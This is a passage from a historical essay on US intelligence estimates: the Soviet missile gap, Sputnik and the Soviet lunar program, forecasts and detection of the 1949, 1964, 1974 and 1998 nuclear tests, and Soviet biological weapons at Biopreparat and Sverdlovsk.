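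The Air Force also stood to gain from high estimates, which helped it argue for more bombers and missiles. That is a good reason to be suspicious of its estimates, but it does little to identify the right number. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and stood to gain from low estimates. Kaplan says other agencies discounted the Army and Navy's estimates partly for this reason, and partly because the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. From August 1960, the Army and Navy's estimates were the closest to the truth.

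### The British comparison

British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence as the Americans. O'Daly (2016), in *Living in the Shadow*, describes their main sources as intercepted signals, American radar in Turkey and, until 1960, the U-2. Between 1957 and 1961 the British estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately than the Americans did, but for most of that time their estimates of the medium- and intermediate-range missiles that could hit Britain were relatively poor.

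Analysts had more evidence about the shorter-range missiles. The Soviets had paraded one through Moscow in 1957, and in 1959 an agent photographed what looked like its trailers on a military train at Frankfurt an der Oder, in East Germany. The British and American ICBM estimates seem to have differed because the analysts assumed different things about Soviet plans. The British assumptions worked better for ICBMs than the American ones did, but the same British analysts did less well on the shorter-range missiles, so their assumptions were not reliable in general.

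The British also worried about institutional bias, but in the opposite direction. In 1960 Field Marshal Gerald Templer, reviewing military intelligence, wrote that no air force could dispassionately judge a weapon that threatened its reason for existing. O'Daly takes him to mean that the Royal Air Force would underestimate Soviet missiles to protect its bombers. The Air Ministry rejected the charge.

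### How the CIA explained its mistake

Sherman Kent was uneasy about the estimates before the true number of missiles was known. His February 1961 briefing note for Dulles described the evidence on production and deployment as "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat was too serious for the agencies to refuse.

Stoertz was franker in his 1968 paper, writing that the estimates "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force. He mainly blamed the shortage of evidence and the United States' limited experience with its own missiles. The estimators had expected a smooth and rapid build-up, and had decided that the lack of firm evidence of deployment could not mean there was none. When their early dates began to look wrong, they meant to correct them gradually, so each new estimate stayed fairly close to the last. Stoertz believed the Soviets had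 decided sometime in 1958 to deploy only a small force of R-7s, and that the test flights had given little hint of this.

A shortage of evidence explains why the estimates were uncertain, but not why they were so high. Analysts who knew as little as Kent described should have given a very wide range, starting at the few launchers they had some reason to believe existed. Instead, their range in February 1960 was 140 to 200, with the Army and Navy at the low end.

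## Reading rocket launches and launch pads: Sputnik and the Soviet lunar program

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The CIA had been writing about a possible Soviet satellite since 1954, but many Americans thought Sputnik had surprised their intelligence agencies. The launch also added to fears of a missile gap.

### What the CIA expected of Sputnik

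In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a joint research effort due to start in July 1957. The Soviet Union soon publicly announced the same plan. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces the CIA's warnings. In September 1954 Richard Bissell, an assistant to the agency's director, had written that a small satellite was almost certainly feasible within three years, and that the two countries were about equally capable of launching one. A National Intelligence Estimate of December 1955 said the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. Another, in March 1957, said they could do it that year and would probably make a major effort to be first.

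Soviet scientists' remarks were a poor guide to Sputnik's launch date. In April 1956 Leonid Sedov, whom the CIA took to be the program's lead scientist, said the satellite might not be ready in time. Analysts could not tell whether the program was in trouble or Sedov wanted the Americans to relax. In July 1957 the CIA reported that a Soviet scientist had said the launch would come in September or October. On 30 September, four days before Sputnik launched, it circulated another scientist's remark that the satellite was still being tested.

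Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, recalled years later that she knew by May 1957 that the launch would come between 20 September and 4 October. The colonel in charge of the relevant committee refused to circulate this because it came from the Soviets, and he believed nothing they said. She bet him a case of champagne and won. Ryan and Keeley found no report of the date from before July, so she may have embellished the story a little. Still, the colonel was wrong to dismiss everything the Soviets said. A government can safely boast about missiles nobody can count, but everyone will know if it promises a satellite within weeks and fails to launch one.

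The CIA's own reviewers found that the March estimate rested more on "educated guesses" than on hard facts. They also pointed out that it had said the Soviets could launch a satellite in 1957, not that they would.

The public was shocked partly because it had seen none of these estimates. President Eisenhower had chosen a satellite rocket, Vanguard, that would be ready a year later than the Army's alternative, because he wanted better science and a project separate from military missiles. The CIA and some of his advisers had warned him that the first country into orbit would gain great prestige, but he was not persuaded, and more intelligence about the launch date would probably not have changed his mind. After the launch he said Sputnik did not worry him, but he did not mention the U-2 photographs that were part of the reason.

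Sputnik was good evidence that the Soviets had a powerful rocket. At the lowest point of its orbit it was moving at about 8 kilometres a second, somewhat faster than a warhead needs to go to reach another continent. It weighed only about 180 pounds, whereas a warhead would be far heavier and have to survive re-entry. But the Soviets had announced a successful ICBM test in August, and Sputnik made that claim much easier to believe.

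A country needs only one rocket to launch a satellite, so Sputnik was no evidence that the Soviet Union had many missiles. Senator Symington nevertheless called it "proof of growing Communist superiority in the all important missile field" (Richelson, 2015, *U.S. Intelligence and the Soviet Space Program*).

### What a rocket's radio signals reveal

During flight, a rocket radios measurements of what is happening inside it to the ground, because its designers often cannot recover the wreckage. Outsiders with a receiver in the right place can intercept these signals, called telemetry. The United States had listening posts in Turkey and Iran, among other places.

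Suppose analysts work out that one channel carries readings from an accelerometer, which measures thrust divided by mass. If the engine's thrust is steady and the reading rises from 1.5 g to 6 g before the engine stops, the rocket's mass must have fallen to a quarter of its starting value, so the rocket burned three quarters of its starting mass as fuel. But a rocket twice as heavy with twice the thrust would give the same readings, so analysts need other evidence, such as a photograph, to work out the rocket's size.

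Telemetry could also help explain a mission. In February 1965 the Soviets launched a satellite under the uninformative name Cosmos 57. By combining telemetry with radar data, CIA analysts eventually established that the flight was a test of an automatic airlock for spacewalks.

The method works only if the rocket flies and the listener finds the signal. American analysts became convinced that Soviet planetary probes were using a radio link that no American station had picked up. They searched for 21 years before hearing it in November 1983, from two spacecraft orbiting Venus, with the help of equipment built to search for extraterrestrial civilisations.

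### Complex J

In May 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, through the Apollo program. American intelligence then looked for a Soviet equivalent. The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs* describes how little evidence analysts had. In a National Intelligence Estimate of April 1961, they had judged that the Soviets could land men on the Moon by about 1969, but this was a guess, since the Soviets had no landing program at the time.

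In 1963 reconnaissance satellites photographed new construction at Tyuratam, including barracks for a large workforce. The site was about four kilometres from the support area for the pad that launched Sputnik and Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, and far from the prototype missile silos. Photo interpreters therefore suspected a connection with human spaceflight before they could see what the workers were building. By April 1964 two massive buildings were going up, and the interpreters named the site Complex J. They compared it with missile silos elsewhere and found nothing similar.

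The complex was evidently for a very large rocket, but such a rocket had more than one possible use. Sayre Stevens, a CIA analyst, drafted reports in 1963 and 1964 that found no convincing evidence of a lunar landing program. In the second he argued that the Soviets were building without much urgency and that a space station was a better explanation. The CIA published neither. Stevens suspected that his superior, Albert Wheelon, was protecting NASA, whose head had been telling people that the Soviets were racing to the Moon. Wheelon did not remember intervening, but said he would have wanted to be certain before the CIA issued a judgment that could affect national policy.

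Stevens's first draft was right. In July 1963 Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, truthfully told the British astronomer Bernard Lovell that the country had rejected a crewed lunar landing for the time being. Stevens's second draft also had a good argument, because the Soviets had originally authorised the N1 rocket to launch a large space station. But in the summer of 1964 Khrushchev secretly approved a lunar landing, a decision that would have made little immediate difference to how the construction site looked.

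Stevens later thought that NASA had influenced him too much. He had expected a Soviet landing program to go through the same long series of visible steps as Apollo, and he could not find them. Mirror imaging had inflated the missile estimates, but here it made him more doubtful of a program that Soviet leaders were about to approve.

### How big was the rocket?

A satellite first photographed a large rocket at Complex J in December 1967. By March 1968 analysts had estimated its height at nearly 100 metres, according to The Space Review's *Inconstant Moon*. Analysts can also estimate a rocket's thrust from photographs. The rocket's dimensions limit the volume of its tanks, that volume and an assumed propellant give its weight, and its engines must produce more thrust than that weight for it to lift off.

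In March 1967, before anyone had seen the rocket, a National Intelligence Estimate estimated from the launch complex that the rocket's first stage would have 8 to 16 million pounds of thrust. By June 1969 the agencies had narrowed this to 12 to 14 million. *CIA's National Intelligence Estimate of March 1967*, an annotated copy of the earlier document, gives the true figure as 9.7 million, which is within the 1967 range. The 1969 range was 24 to 44 percent too high, even though it was based on much better photographs.

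Telemetry might have exposed the error, but the analysts had none. The Space Review's *Peeking behind the iron curtain* quotes a recently released passage from the 1971 estimate, which says that all estimates of the rocket's capabilities came from photography. The analysts had also assumed conventional propellants and engines close to the state of the art.

### When would the Soviets land?

The next table compares the main American judgments with what was happening on the Soviet side. Most of the Soviet dates come from the annotated 1967 estimate.

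| Date | American judgment | Soviet program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1961 | Landing possible by about 1969 | No landing program |
| April 1963 | Better than even chance that the Soviets would try to beat or closely rival Apollo | Leaders still undecided |
| 1965 | Probably not competing with Apollo; landing possible by mid-1969 at the earliest | Secretly approved in 1964, with a landing planned for 1967–68 |
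| March 1967 | Mid-to-late 1969 at the earliest; 1970–71 most likely | Landing planned for the third quarter of 1969 at the earliest |
| June 1969 | Unlikely before 1972, though late 1971 was possible | First N1 had failed in February |

The agencies were right that the Soviets were behind, which was what mattered most to NASA. In 1967 they were even more realistic about the schedule than the Soviet planners. But no Soviet cosmonaut ever landed on the Moon, so every landing date they gave was too early. CIA's *The Soviet Space Program* (1969) acknowledges that this was partly because the estimators had assumed a high level of success. They knew that failures could delay a mission by a year or two, but could not predict which ones would happen.

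The 1965 judgment mistook a lack of progress for a lack of intention. The Soviets were too far behind to compete with Apollo, but their leaders were trying to, and some of the program's managers still believed they could win. In October of that year, a panel of CIA advisers judged that a Soviet landing program, if one existed, was 0 to 18 months behind. The Space Review calls this estimate remarkably accurate, which seems generous given that the Soviet effort had started three years late and never landed a cosmonaut on the Moon.

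Flight tests were a better guide to Soviet progress than public statements. The cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov told a Czech reporter in 1965 that if the Americans landed in "1969 + X", the Soviets would land in "1969 + (X–1)". In April 1967 he died on the first crewed flight of the new Soyuz spacecraft, and the Soviets launched no one else for 18 months. By June 1969 the four-stage version of the Proton, the large rocket they were using for flights around the Moon, had failed in 7 of its 11 launches. People tracking the launches could see this record regardless of what the Soviets announced.

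Even so, analysts misunderstood the purpose of some flights. In September 1968 the uncrewed spacecraft Zond 5 flew around the Moon and came down in the Indian Ocean. The CIA thought the Zond flights were testing equipment for a landing, so it expected Proton's failures to delay it. But the Soviets had two separate programs. *The Soviet Reach for the Moon* (Johnson, 1995) explains that the L-1 program was to send cosmonauts around the Moon in Zond spacecraft, while the L-3 program was to land a single cosmonaut using the N1.

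### Four failures, three of them noticed

The N1 first flew on 21 February 1969 and failed soon after launch. American intelligence missed the flight because the rocket never rose high enough for the radar in Turkey to detect it, and photo interpreters had no reason to search for wreckage far from the pad. The 1971 estimate says the Soviets appeared to have planned a launch for 22 February but cancelled it. The analysts had predicted the launch to within a day, then took their failure to detect it as a sign that it had been cancelled. Some later accounts say British intelligence did record the flight, though Stevens thought the British would have told the Americans if they had.

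The June 1969 estimate therefore stated that the rocket had not flown and that there was no evidence of major technical difficulties. Two weeks later, on 3 July, the second N1 fell back and exploded on its pad. Cosmonauts who had seen the explosion attended the American embassy's Independence Day party the next day, but none of them mentioned it. Seismic sensors had picked up a large explosion, and a Corona satellite photographed the site on 3 August. According to The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 4)*, a photo interpreter named Jack Rooney examined the film in mid-August. It showed that a lightning tower was down, the gratings over the exhaust trenches were gone, and scorch marks covered the pad.

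The third N1 broke up less than a minute into its flight in June 1971. The fourth flew for 103 seconds on 23 November 1972, and this time the Americans intercepted signals from it, according to The Space Review's *Big Bird and the Big Mother*. The National Security Agency, which runs American signals intelligence, counted this launch as the third and still repeated the mistaken estimate of 12 to 14 million pounds of thrust.

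### Rivals, money and priorities

Satellite photographs of a rocket did not reveal the quarrels among the people building it. In 1967 the CIA thought the N1 might use the Proton's stages as its own upper stages, which would have saved a lot of work. Sergei Korolev, who designed the N1, never considered this because the Proton belonged to a rival designer, Vladimir Chelomei. The Space Review's *The Soviet space program as seen from Washington, 1964–1968* points out that Korolev's name appears only once in a 1964 CIA report on Soviet human spaceflight. The same report lists more than a hundred medical researchers, because doctors published papers and rocket designers did not.

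Spending estimates were not much help either. The 1969 estimate put Soviet spending on space in 1968 at the equivalent of $6.4 billion in American program costs, but it could not clearly separate military from civilian spending, and it said that Soviet statements gave no indication of priorities. It also reported no sign of urgency in the pace of work at Complex J. But slow work can result from a lack of money rather than a lack of urgency, and the lunar program was short of funds after Khrushchev's fall in 1964.

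The end of the program was just as hard to see. Between December 1973 and January 1974, a satellite photographed the lower stages of an N1 on the repaired pad, and the Soviets were planning a fifth launch for August 1974. They cancelled the program in May, after the leadership of the space industry changed.

### The denial

After Apollo succeeded, Soviet officials claimed they had never tried to send people to the Moon. Many Western commentators believed them, including Walter Cronkite, the best-known American television newsman. The CIA had photographs of the N1, but they were secret. NASA's head, James Webb, had told Congress several times about a giant Soviet rocket, but he was asking for money at the time, so sceptics had some reason to discount what he said.

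The denial was also plausible because it had once been true. Keldysh's remark to Lovell had led newspapers to claim in 1963 that NASA was racing itself, and no public evidence showed that the Soviets had changed their minds in 1964. The Soviet Union did not admit to the lunar program until 1989. In April 1990, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yes, There Was a Moon Race* used the new disclosures to explain why no cosmonaut had gone to the Moon, and blamed bureaucratic struggles and bitter personal clashes.

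## Forecasting and detecting nuclear tests: 1949, 1964 and 1998

A nuclear explosion is much easier to detect than a rocket that fails soon after launch. It shakes the ground, and in the open air it also scatters radioactive dust that winds can carry around the world. Forecasting a test is harder than detecting one, because the preparations are far smaller than the explosion and easier to hide. The table shows what American agencies expected before each of four tests and how outsiders learned of it.

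| Test | American forecast beforehand | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 at the earliest | An American aircraft collected radioactive dust five days later |
| China, 16 October 1964 | Official estimate in August: after the end of 1964. Secretary of State in September: soon | China announced it, and American instruments confirmed it the same day |
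| India, 18 May 1974 | No warning | India announced it the same day |
| India, 11 May 1998 | No warning | India announced it the same day, and seismographs recorded it |

### Why American analysts expected 1953

In October 1946, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, Steury (2005) writes that later forecasts became "more precise but less accurate". By July 1948, the CIA thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. It repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. According to Burr (2009), one CIA office repeated it again on 20 September, three weeks after the test, because its analysts had so little contact with the people doing scientific intelligence.

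Analysts estimated the earliest date for a Soviet bomb from the pace of the American program. Lowenhaupt's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* quotes a June 1947 report from the office where he worked. The analysts believed that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb about 31 months after that, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

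This was mirror imaging, but the American timetable fit rather well. The first Soviet reactor had started on 25 December 1946, about six months earlier than the analysts guessed. Counting the same interval from that date would have given a forecast of early August 1949, three weeks before the actual test. The match must be partly luck, since a ruined economy slowed the Soviets and stolen American designs helped them.

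The analysts put the most probable date much later because they doubted that the Soviets could match the American pace. One reason was their low opinion of Soviet industry. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* describes how Leslie Groves, who expected the Soviets to need 20 years, had consulted the companies that built his plants. A DuPont official told him that Soviet workers at an ammonia plant in Moscow had let machinery "pound itself to death". A Union Carbide executive thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235 by pushing a uranium gas through very fine barriers. But in June 1945 the president of DuPont said they would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant if they had the basic plans. That would have pointed to about 1950, so not all of Groves's advisers supported his 20-year estimate.

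The other reason was the analysts' estimate of the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up the rich foreign ores, and the Soviets had to use ore that was often only 1 or 2 percent uranium. In 1947 the analysts, using prewar geological surveys, estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide and another 2,200 tons in the ground. They did not know that the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals.

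They did have evidence that the Soviets expected to use much more uranium than this. In December 1946 an engineer from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun making metallic calcium for the Soviet Union. The order soon reached 30 tons of exceptionally pure calcium a month. American industry used only 3 to 5 tons a year outside atomic work. Calcium can turn uranium compounds into metal, and 30 tons was enough to make about 60 tons of uranium. British and American investigators looked for other uses for the calcium and found none that might explain the order.

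The June 1947 report acknowledged that this much calcium implied two large plutonium reactors, but argued that the Soviets didn't have enough ore to supply them and that the program was not going well. The calcium evidence and the ore estimate continued to conflict until the test. By mid-1949, the calcium already delivered could have produced about 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the ore estimate put the probable amount at 850 tons.

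Lowenhaupt calls the analysts' confidence in the ore estimate "hubris". Steury suggests that they were scientists who trusted geological data more than reports from spies. Either way, they made a logical mistake by treating the surveys as evidence of a maximum. The surveys listed only ore that geologists had found, so they could support only a minimum. The calcium showed how much uranium the Soviet government planned to process, and the government had presumably asked its own geologists first.

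### What the German scientists' letters revealed

Letters helped Western analysts make sense of the calcium. By the end of 1945 the Soviets had recruited well over a hundred German technicians for atomic work, grouped around a few good scientists. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* recounts how British and American intelligence intercepted their mail. Most of it gave only a post-office box in Moscow, but in October 1946 Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for the German wartime project, sent a letter from Elektrostal, a town about 60 kilometres east of the capital. Adolf Krebs, a German scientist whom the Soviets had flown in for a job interview, then fled to the West and reported that Riehl's group was producing uranium there. A shipping document from July 1947 showed three railway wagons of Bitterfeld calcium bound for the same town.

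These sources showed where and why the Soviets were making uranium, but not how soon they would have a bomb. The sources also became less informative after four scientists who had been to the Soviet Union for interviews defected in early 1947. The Soviets then stopped telling any East German about the work and began censoring the letters heavily.

The censors let through many descriptions of the weather. In 1951 British analysts compared the weather described in letters from one group of radiation biologists with charts of the whole Soviet Union, and found that only a stretch of the Urals fitted every letter. One writer had also described a journey with a stop in a city with an underground railway, a night in a large town, five hours on a train and two on a bus. The analysts checked this route against railway timetables and narrowed the location to the area around Kyshtym. The reactor there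 had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, which had been tested two years before the analysts found the area.

### Dust over the Pacific

The detection network existed because some officials did not want to depend on the forecast. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a former banker who had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission, asked what arrangements existed to detect a foreign test and learned there were none. Intelligence officials considered listening for the sound of an explosion, recording its tremor and collecting its debris, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. That September General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, gave the job to the air force. American tests in the Pacific the next spring showed that filters on aircraft collected debris well.

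Supporters of the network had to fight for money, and the forecast gave critics a good argument for waiting. *The Detection of Joe 1*, the air force's inside account by Northrup and Rock, says that a $30 million request for the network was cut to $6 million. In mid-September 1949, while laboratories were examining the Soviet debris, the defence research board ordered a halt to further spending on detection, and its chairman had to reverse the order.

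On 3 September a weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska with filter paper exposed to the air. One paper gave 85 counts a minute on a radiation counter, above the alert threshold of 50, which the air force had lowered from 100 at the start of August. A second paper from the same flight gave 153, so the cloud would probably have triggered an alert under the old threshold too, but by a much smaller margin. This was the network's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes.

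Staff in Washington plotted repeated measurements of the radioactivity to see how quickly it faded, and the samples looked more and more like fresh fission debris. A chart from Friday's briefing still showed 1951 as the earliest possible year for a Soviet test. The air force alerted the British, whose next routine sampling flight was not due until 14 September. By 16 September, the air force had flown 92 special flights and collected more than 500 radioactive samples, between Guam and the North Pole and as far east as the British Isles.

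### How chemists dated the explosion

Fission produces many radioactive isotopes in known proportions, and each decays at its own rate. The ratio between a fast-decaying isotope and a slower one therefore works as a clock. Let R₀ be the ratio of their radioactivity just after the explosion, R the ratio in the sample, and λ₁ and λ₂ their decay rates per day. The number of days since the explosion is

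t = ln(R₀ ÷ R) ÷ (λ₁ − λ₂)

For example, barium-140 loses half its radioactivity in about 13 days and zirconium-95 in about 64, so their decay rates are 0.054 and 0.011 per day. If the ratio of barium to zirconium has fallen to 65 percent of its starting value, the explosion happened about ten days earlier. A 10 percent error in the ratio would change the estimated date by only about two days.

The chemists also needed reliable starting values, and Los Alamos irradiated material over a weekend to supply a missing one. The air force dated the explosion to 27–30 August, and meteorologists who traced the winds backwards dated it to 27–29 August. Both ranges included the true date, 29 August.

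Debris can also identify the fuel, since plutonium and uranium-235 split into slightly different proportions of isotopes. The air force's scientists decided that the bomb had used plutonium surrounded by ordinary uranium. The Navy had independent evidence from rain. In *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford describe how their laboratory collected rainwater from a clean aluminium roof in Kodiak, Alaska. Adding aluminium sulphate made the fine particles clump and sink. From this sludge, chemists separated a trace of material that gave off about ten alpha particles a minute, whose tracks in photographic emulsion had lengths consistent with plutonium. Later isotopic analysis pointed to an explosion rather than a reactor accident, which had been the main innocent explanation.

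The sound of the explosion had reached American microphones as well, but nobody recognised it at first. Once the analysts knew roughly when and where to look, they found weak signals at two stations. From these they located the test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and estimated its yield at about 20 kilotons.

President Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it happened. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the forecast had been wrong by only "a few months". That was true of the earliest possible date, but the most probable date was off by nearly four years. The agency's head of scientific intelligence, Willard Machle, complained of an "almost total failure" and blamed the reliance on old geology.

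### Lop Nur: a good view of the site, a wrong guess about the fuel

American analysts could see much more of the Chinese program than they had seen of the Soviet one, because they had photographs from satellites and from U-2s flown by Taiwanese pilots. CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), a Special National Intelligence Estimate issued on 26 August, concluded from photographs taken earlier that month that a facility near Lop Nur, in the western desert, was a nuclear test site. It had a 325-foot tower at the centre of a partly finished circle nearly four miles across, with bunkers and places for instruments. The analysts thought the site could be ready in about two months, and China tested its bomb there 51 days after the estimate was issued.

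Even so, the agencies concluded that the test would probably come after the end of 1964, because they thought China lacked the fuel. They had identified only one reactor that could make plutonium for bombs, a small one at Baotou, which they believed had started in late 1963 or early 1964. They estimated that China would need at least 18 months from then to finish a device, which meant mid-1965 at the earliest.

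The two conclusions were hard to reconcile. In their estimate, the agencies called it "incongruous" to prepare a test site without having a device nearly ready. They explained this by noting that other Chinese projects had advanced unevenly and that a remote site needed early preparation. They also considered whether China had a hidden second reactor. They had photographed only about half of the places where geography would allow one, so not finding it was weak evidence that it didn't exist.

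The fuel came from a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou that the Americans had already photographed. The plant could separate uranium-235, but analysts had dismissed it. Hughes (1964), the State Department's intelligence chief, explains why in *The Chinese Test*. The plant had no electric power when analysts first saw it in 1959. In September 1963 it looked complete, but they judged that it wasn't running. Most experts also thought that a single building of that size could not enrich uranium enough for a bomb, and they expected the Chinese to add a second. More photographs would not necessarily have corrected these judgments, because the analysts were wrong about what the building could do.

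Other officials relied more on the test site. John McCone, the director of the CIA, recalls in *Memorandum for the Record* (1964) that in mid-September he told eight Western European governments to expect a test within 30 to 60 days. On 29 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk said publicly that China might test its first bomb "in the near future". Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, says the US government spoke early to soften the test's effect on world opinion. Rusk also stressed that one explosion would not give China a stockpile or modern means of delivering bombs (Real Time 1960s, *Rusk Predicts Nuclear Explosion by Communist China*).

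The test took place on 16 October. The White House's *Statement by the President on Chinese Communist Detonation of Nuclear Devices* (1964) confirmed it the same day and called it "no surprise". On 17 October McCone was still telling the National Security Council that the bomb's plutonium could have come from Baotou and a suspected second reactor, and that Lanzhou would not operate for two or three years. By 20 October, however, the debris had shown that the device contained uranium-235. Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded the result in his diary with the words "to our surprise" (reproduced in Burr and Richelson, 2001, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*).

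The source of the uranium affected estimates of how many bombs China could build. If it had come from the Soviet Union before the two countries quarrelled, China might have enough for only one or two. If it came from an unknown Chinese plant, there could be many more. In November Hughes thought Lanzhou alone was a "feasible but only just feasible" explanation, though it was the correct one.

### How India hid its preparations

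India first tested a nuclear device in May 1974, underground near Pokhran in the Rajasthan desert. American agencies knew that India had a reactor that could make plutonium, but gave no warning of the test. An official post-mortem blamed the low priority they had given the Indian program and poor communication between the people collecting information and those analysing it. The agencies did not know India's intentions and had not been looking hard for signs of a decision to test.

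In late 1995 American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for another test at Pokhran. That December the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed satellite evidence to senior Indian officials and urged them not to go ahead. The press also reported the preparations. India did not test, though it is still unclear how much American pressure influenced this.

The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) came to power in March 1998 after promising in its manifesto to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal. It approved a test within weeks. According to later Indian accounts, army engineers worked mostly at night and returned vehicles to the same places before morning so that successive photographs would look alike. They covered cables and shaped piles of sand to look as though the wind had formed them. Scientists visited in army uniform under false names. Few people in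 the government knew of the plan, and Indian officials gave American diplomats the impression that a defence review would come before any decision.

India announced three explosions on 11 May and two more on 13 May. Seismographs around the world recorded the first group within minutes. Most outside seismologists estimated its combined yield at 10 to 20 kilotons, well below India's claim of about 45. They found no clear signal from the two later explosions, which India said were very small. Detection worked much better than forecasting, but it could not confirm all of India's claims.

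### The Jeremiah panel

George Tenet, the director of the CIA, asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out why the agencies had given no warning. Jeremiah presented his panel's main findings in June 1998. On intelligence collection, the panel found that the agencies had too few human sources, coordinated their efforts poorly, and gathered more satellite pictures than their analysts could examine. It also acknowledged that India was a hard target. Its nuclear program was largely home-grown, so its preparations did not necessarily resemble those analysts knew from other countries.

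The panel also criticized assumptions that intelligence analysts and policy officials had shared. They had expected the BJP to treat its manifesto as American politicians often treat theirs, and to become more cautious in office. They had also thought India would not risk sanctions and the loss of foreign investment. The panel recommended bringing in outside experts to challenge such assumptions, especially when a new government takes power.

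The two failures made each other worse. Analysts who doubted that India would test had less reason to search the photographs closely, and seeing nothing unusual in them seemed to confirm their doubts.

### What showing the pictures taught India

The 1995 disclosure probably helped India hide its 1998 test preparations. The pictures and the objections that came with them gave Indian officials a good idea of what American satellites could see and which activities had aroused suspicion. India also had its own remote-sensing satellites, so its engineers could have worked out some of this themselves. But the precautions they took in 1998 were meant to defeat the same kind of comparison between photographs that had exposed the preparations in 1995.

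Once India knew what the American analysts looked for, photographs of a quiet site were much weaker evidence that India was not preparing a test, and the analysts could have allowed for this.

Disclosure does little harm when the other side cannot easily hide the trace. In 1949 Truman did not explain how the United States had detected the Soviet test, and the government kept the plutonium finding secret for more than a dozen years. Soviet spies in the British embassy learned the method anyway, but the Soviets could not stop the dust from spreading as long as they tested in the open air. Rusk's announcement in 1964 was also fairly safe, because China could hardly conceal a 325-foot tower and wanted the world to know about its bomb. By contrast, India needed only a few changes to its work routine at Pokhran to hide much of what satellites had detected.

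Showing India the pictures may still have been the right decision. In 1995 they were valuable because they could be used to try to prevent a test, and India did not test for nearly two and a half years. In 1998 a warning might have done little more than help American officials prepare their response, since Jeremiah doubted that they could have persuaded the new government not to test.

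## Programs with few visible traces: Soviet biological weapons and Aum Shinrikyo

Nuclear weapons and long-range missiles need reactors, launch pads and railway lines, which are hard to hide completely. Biological and chemical weapons need much less infrastructure. Scientists can grow dangerous bacteria in an ordinary building with equipment that vaccine makers also use. Because bacteria multiply, a program can begin with a sample in a test tube instead of thousands of tons of ore. Chemical weapons take more raw material, but much of it also has industrial uses.

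The purpose of biological research is especially hard to judge from outside. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and producing biological weapons but allows research on defences against them. An outsider who learns that a military laboratory is working with anthrax has therefore not necessarily found a weapons program.

### A weapons program with a civilian cover

The Soviet Union signed the convention but kept developing biological weapons. From the mid-1970s it built Biopreparat, a huge and supposedly civilian research organisation. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes it using internal Soviet documents. Biopreparat employed several thousand scientists and technicians, according to *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001). Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, told the US Congress that Biopreparat had more than half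 of the program's staff (*Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, Alibek, 1998).

The civilian cover gave outsiders an innocent explanation for the buildings, equipment and biologists. The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days if Moscow had given the order, but even a perfect photograph would have shown a factory and no stockpile. The United States learned the plant's full extent only when an American team visited in 1995, after Kazakhstan became independent.

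### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported that a germ accident in the Soviet Union had killed thousands of people. Early the next year it added that anthrax had escaped in April 1979 from a secret military installation near Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the American response through declassified documents. The CIA had heard from an émigré that 40 to 60 people had died, and at first it treated a weapons accident as only one possible explanation.

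Analysts then went back to satellite photographs and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and signs that the defence minister had visited. They had held this evidence for months, but as with the sound of the first Soviet atomic test, nobody recognised its significance until another source told them where and when to look.

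The Soviet government said the victims had eaten tainted meat. This was plausible, because anthrax was endemic in the area and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. American agencies believed spores had escaped into the air, but people kept dying for nearly two months, which seemed too long if they had all inhaled spores from a single leak. The agencies therefore supposed that the first victims had inhaled spores and the later ones had eaten meat from cattle that the same leak had infected.

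The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the evidence, and he was sceptical. He saw no sign of the intestinal anthrax that the second half of the American explanation required, and most of the reports came second-hand from Soviet doctors. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk had also noticed nothing unusual, though a few dozen deaths would be easy to miss in a city of 1.2 million. Meselson was also wary because the same agencies were accusing the Soviet Union's allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that his investigations helped to show was unsubstantiated.

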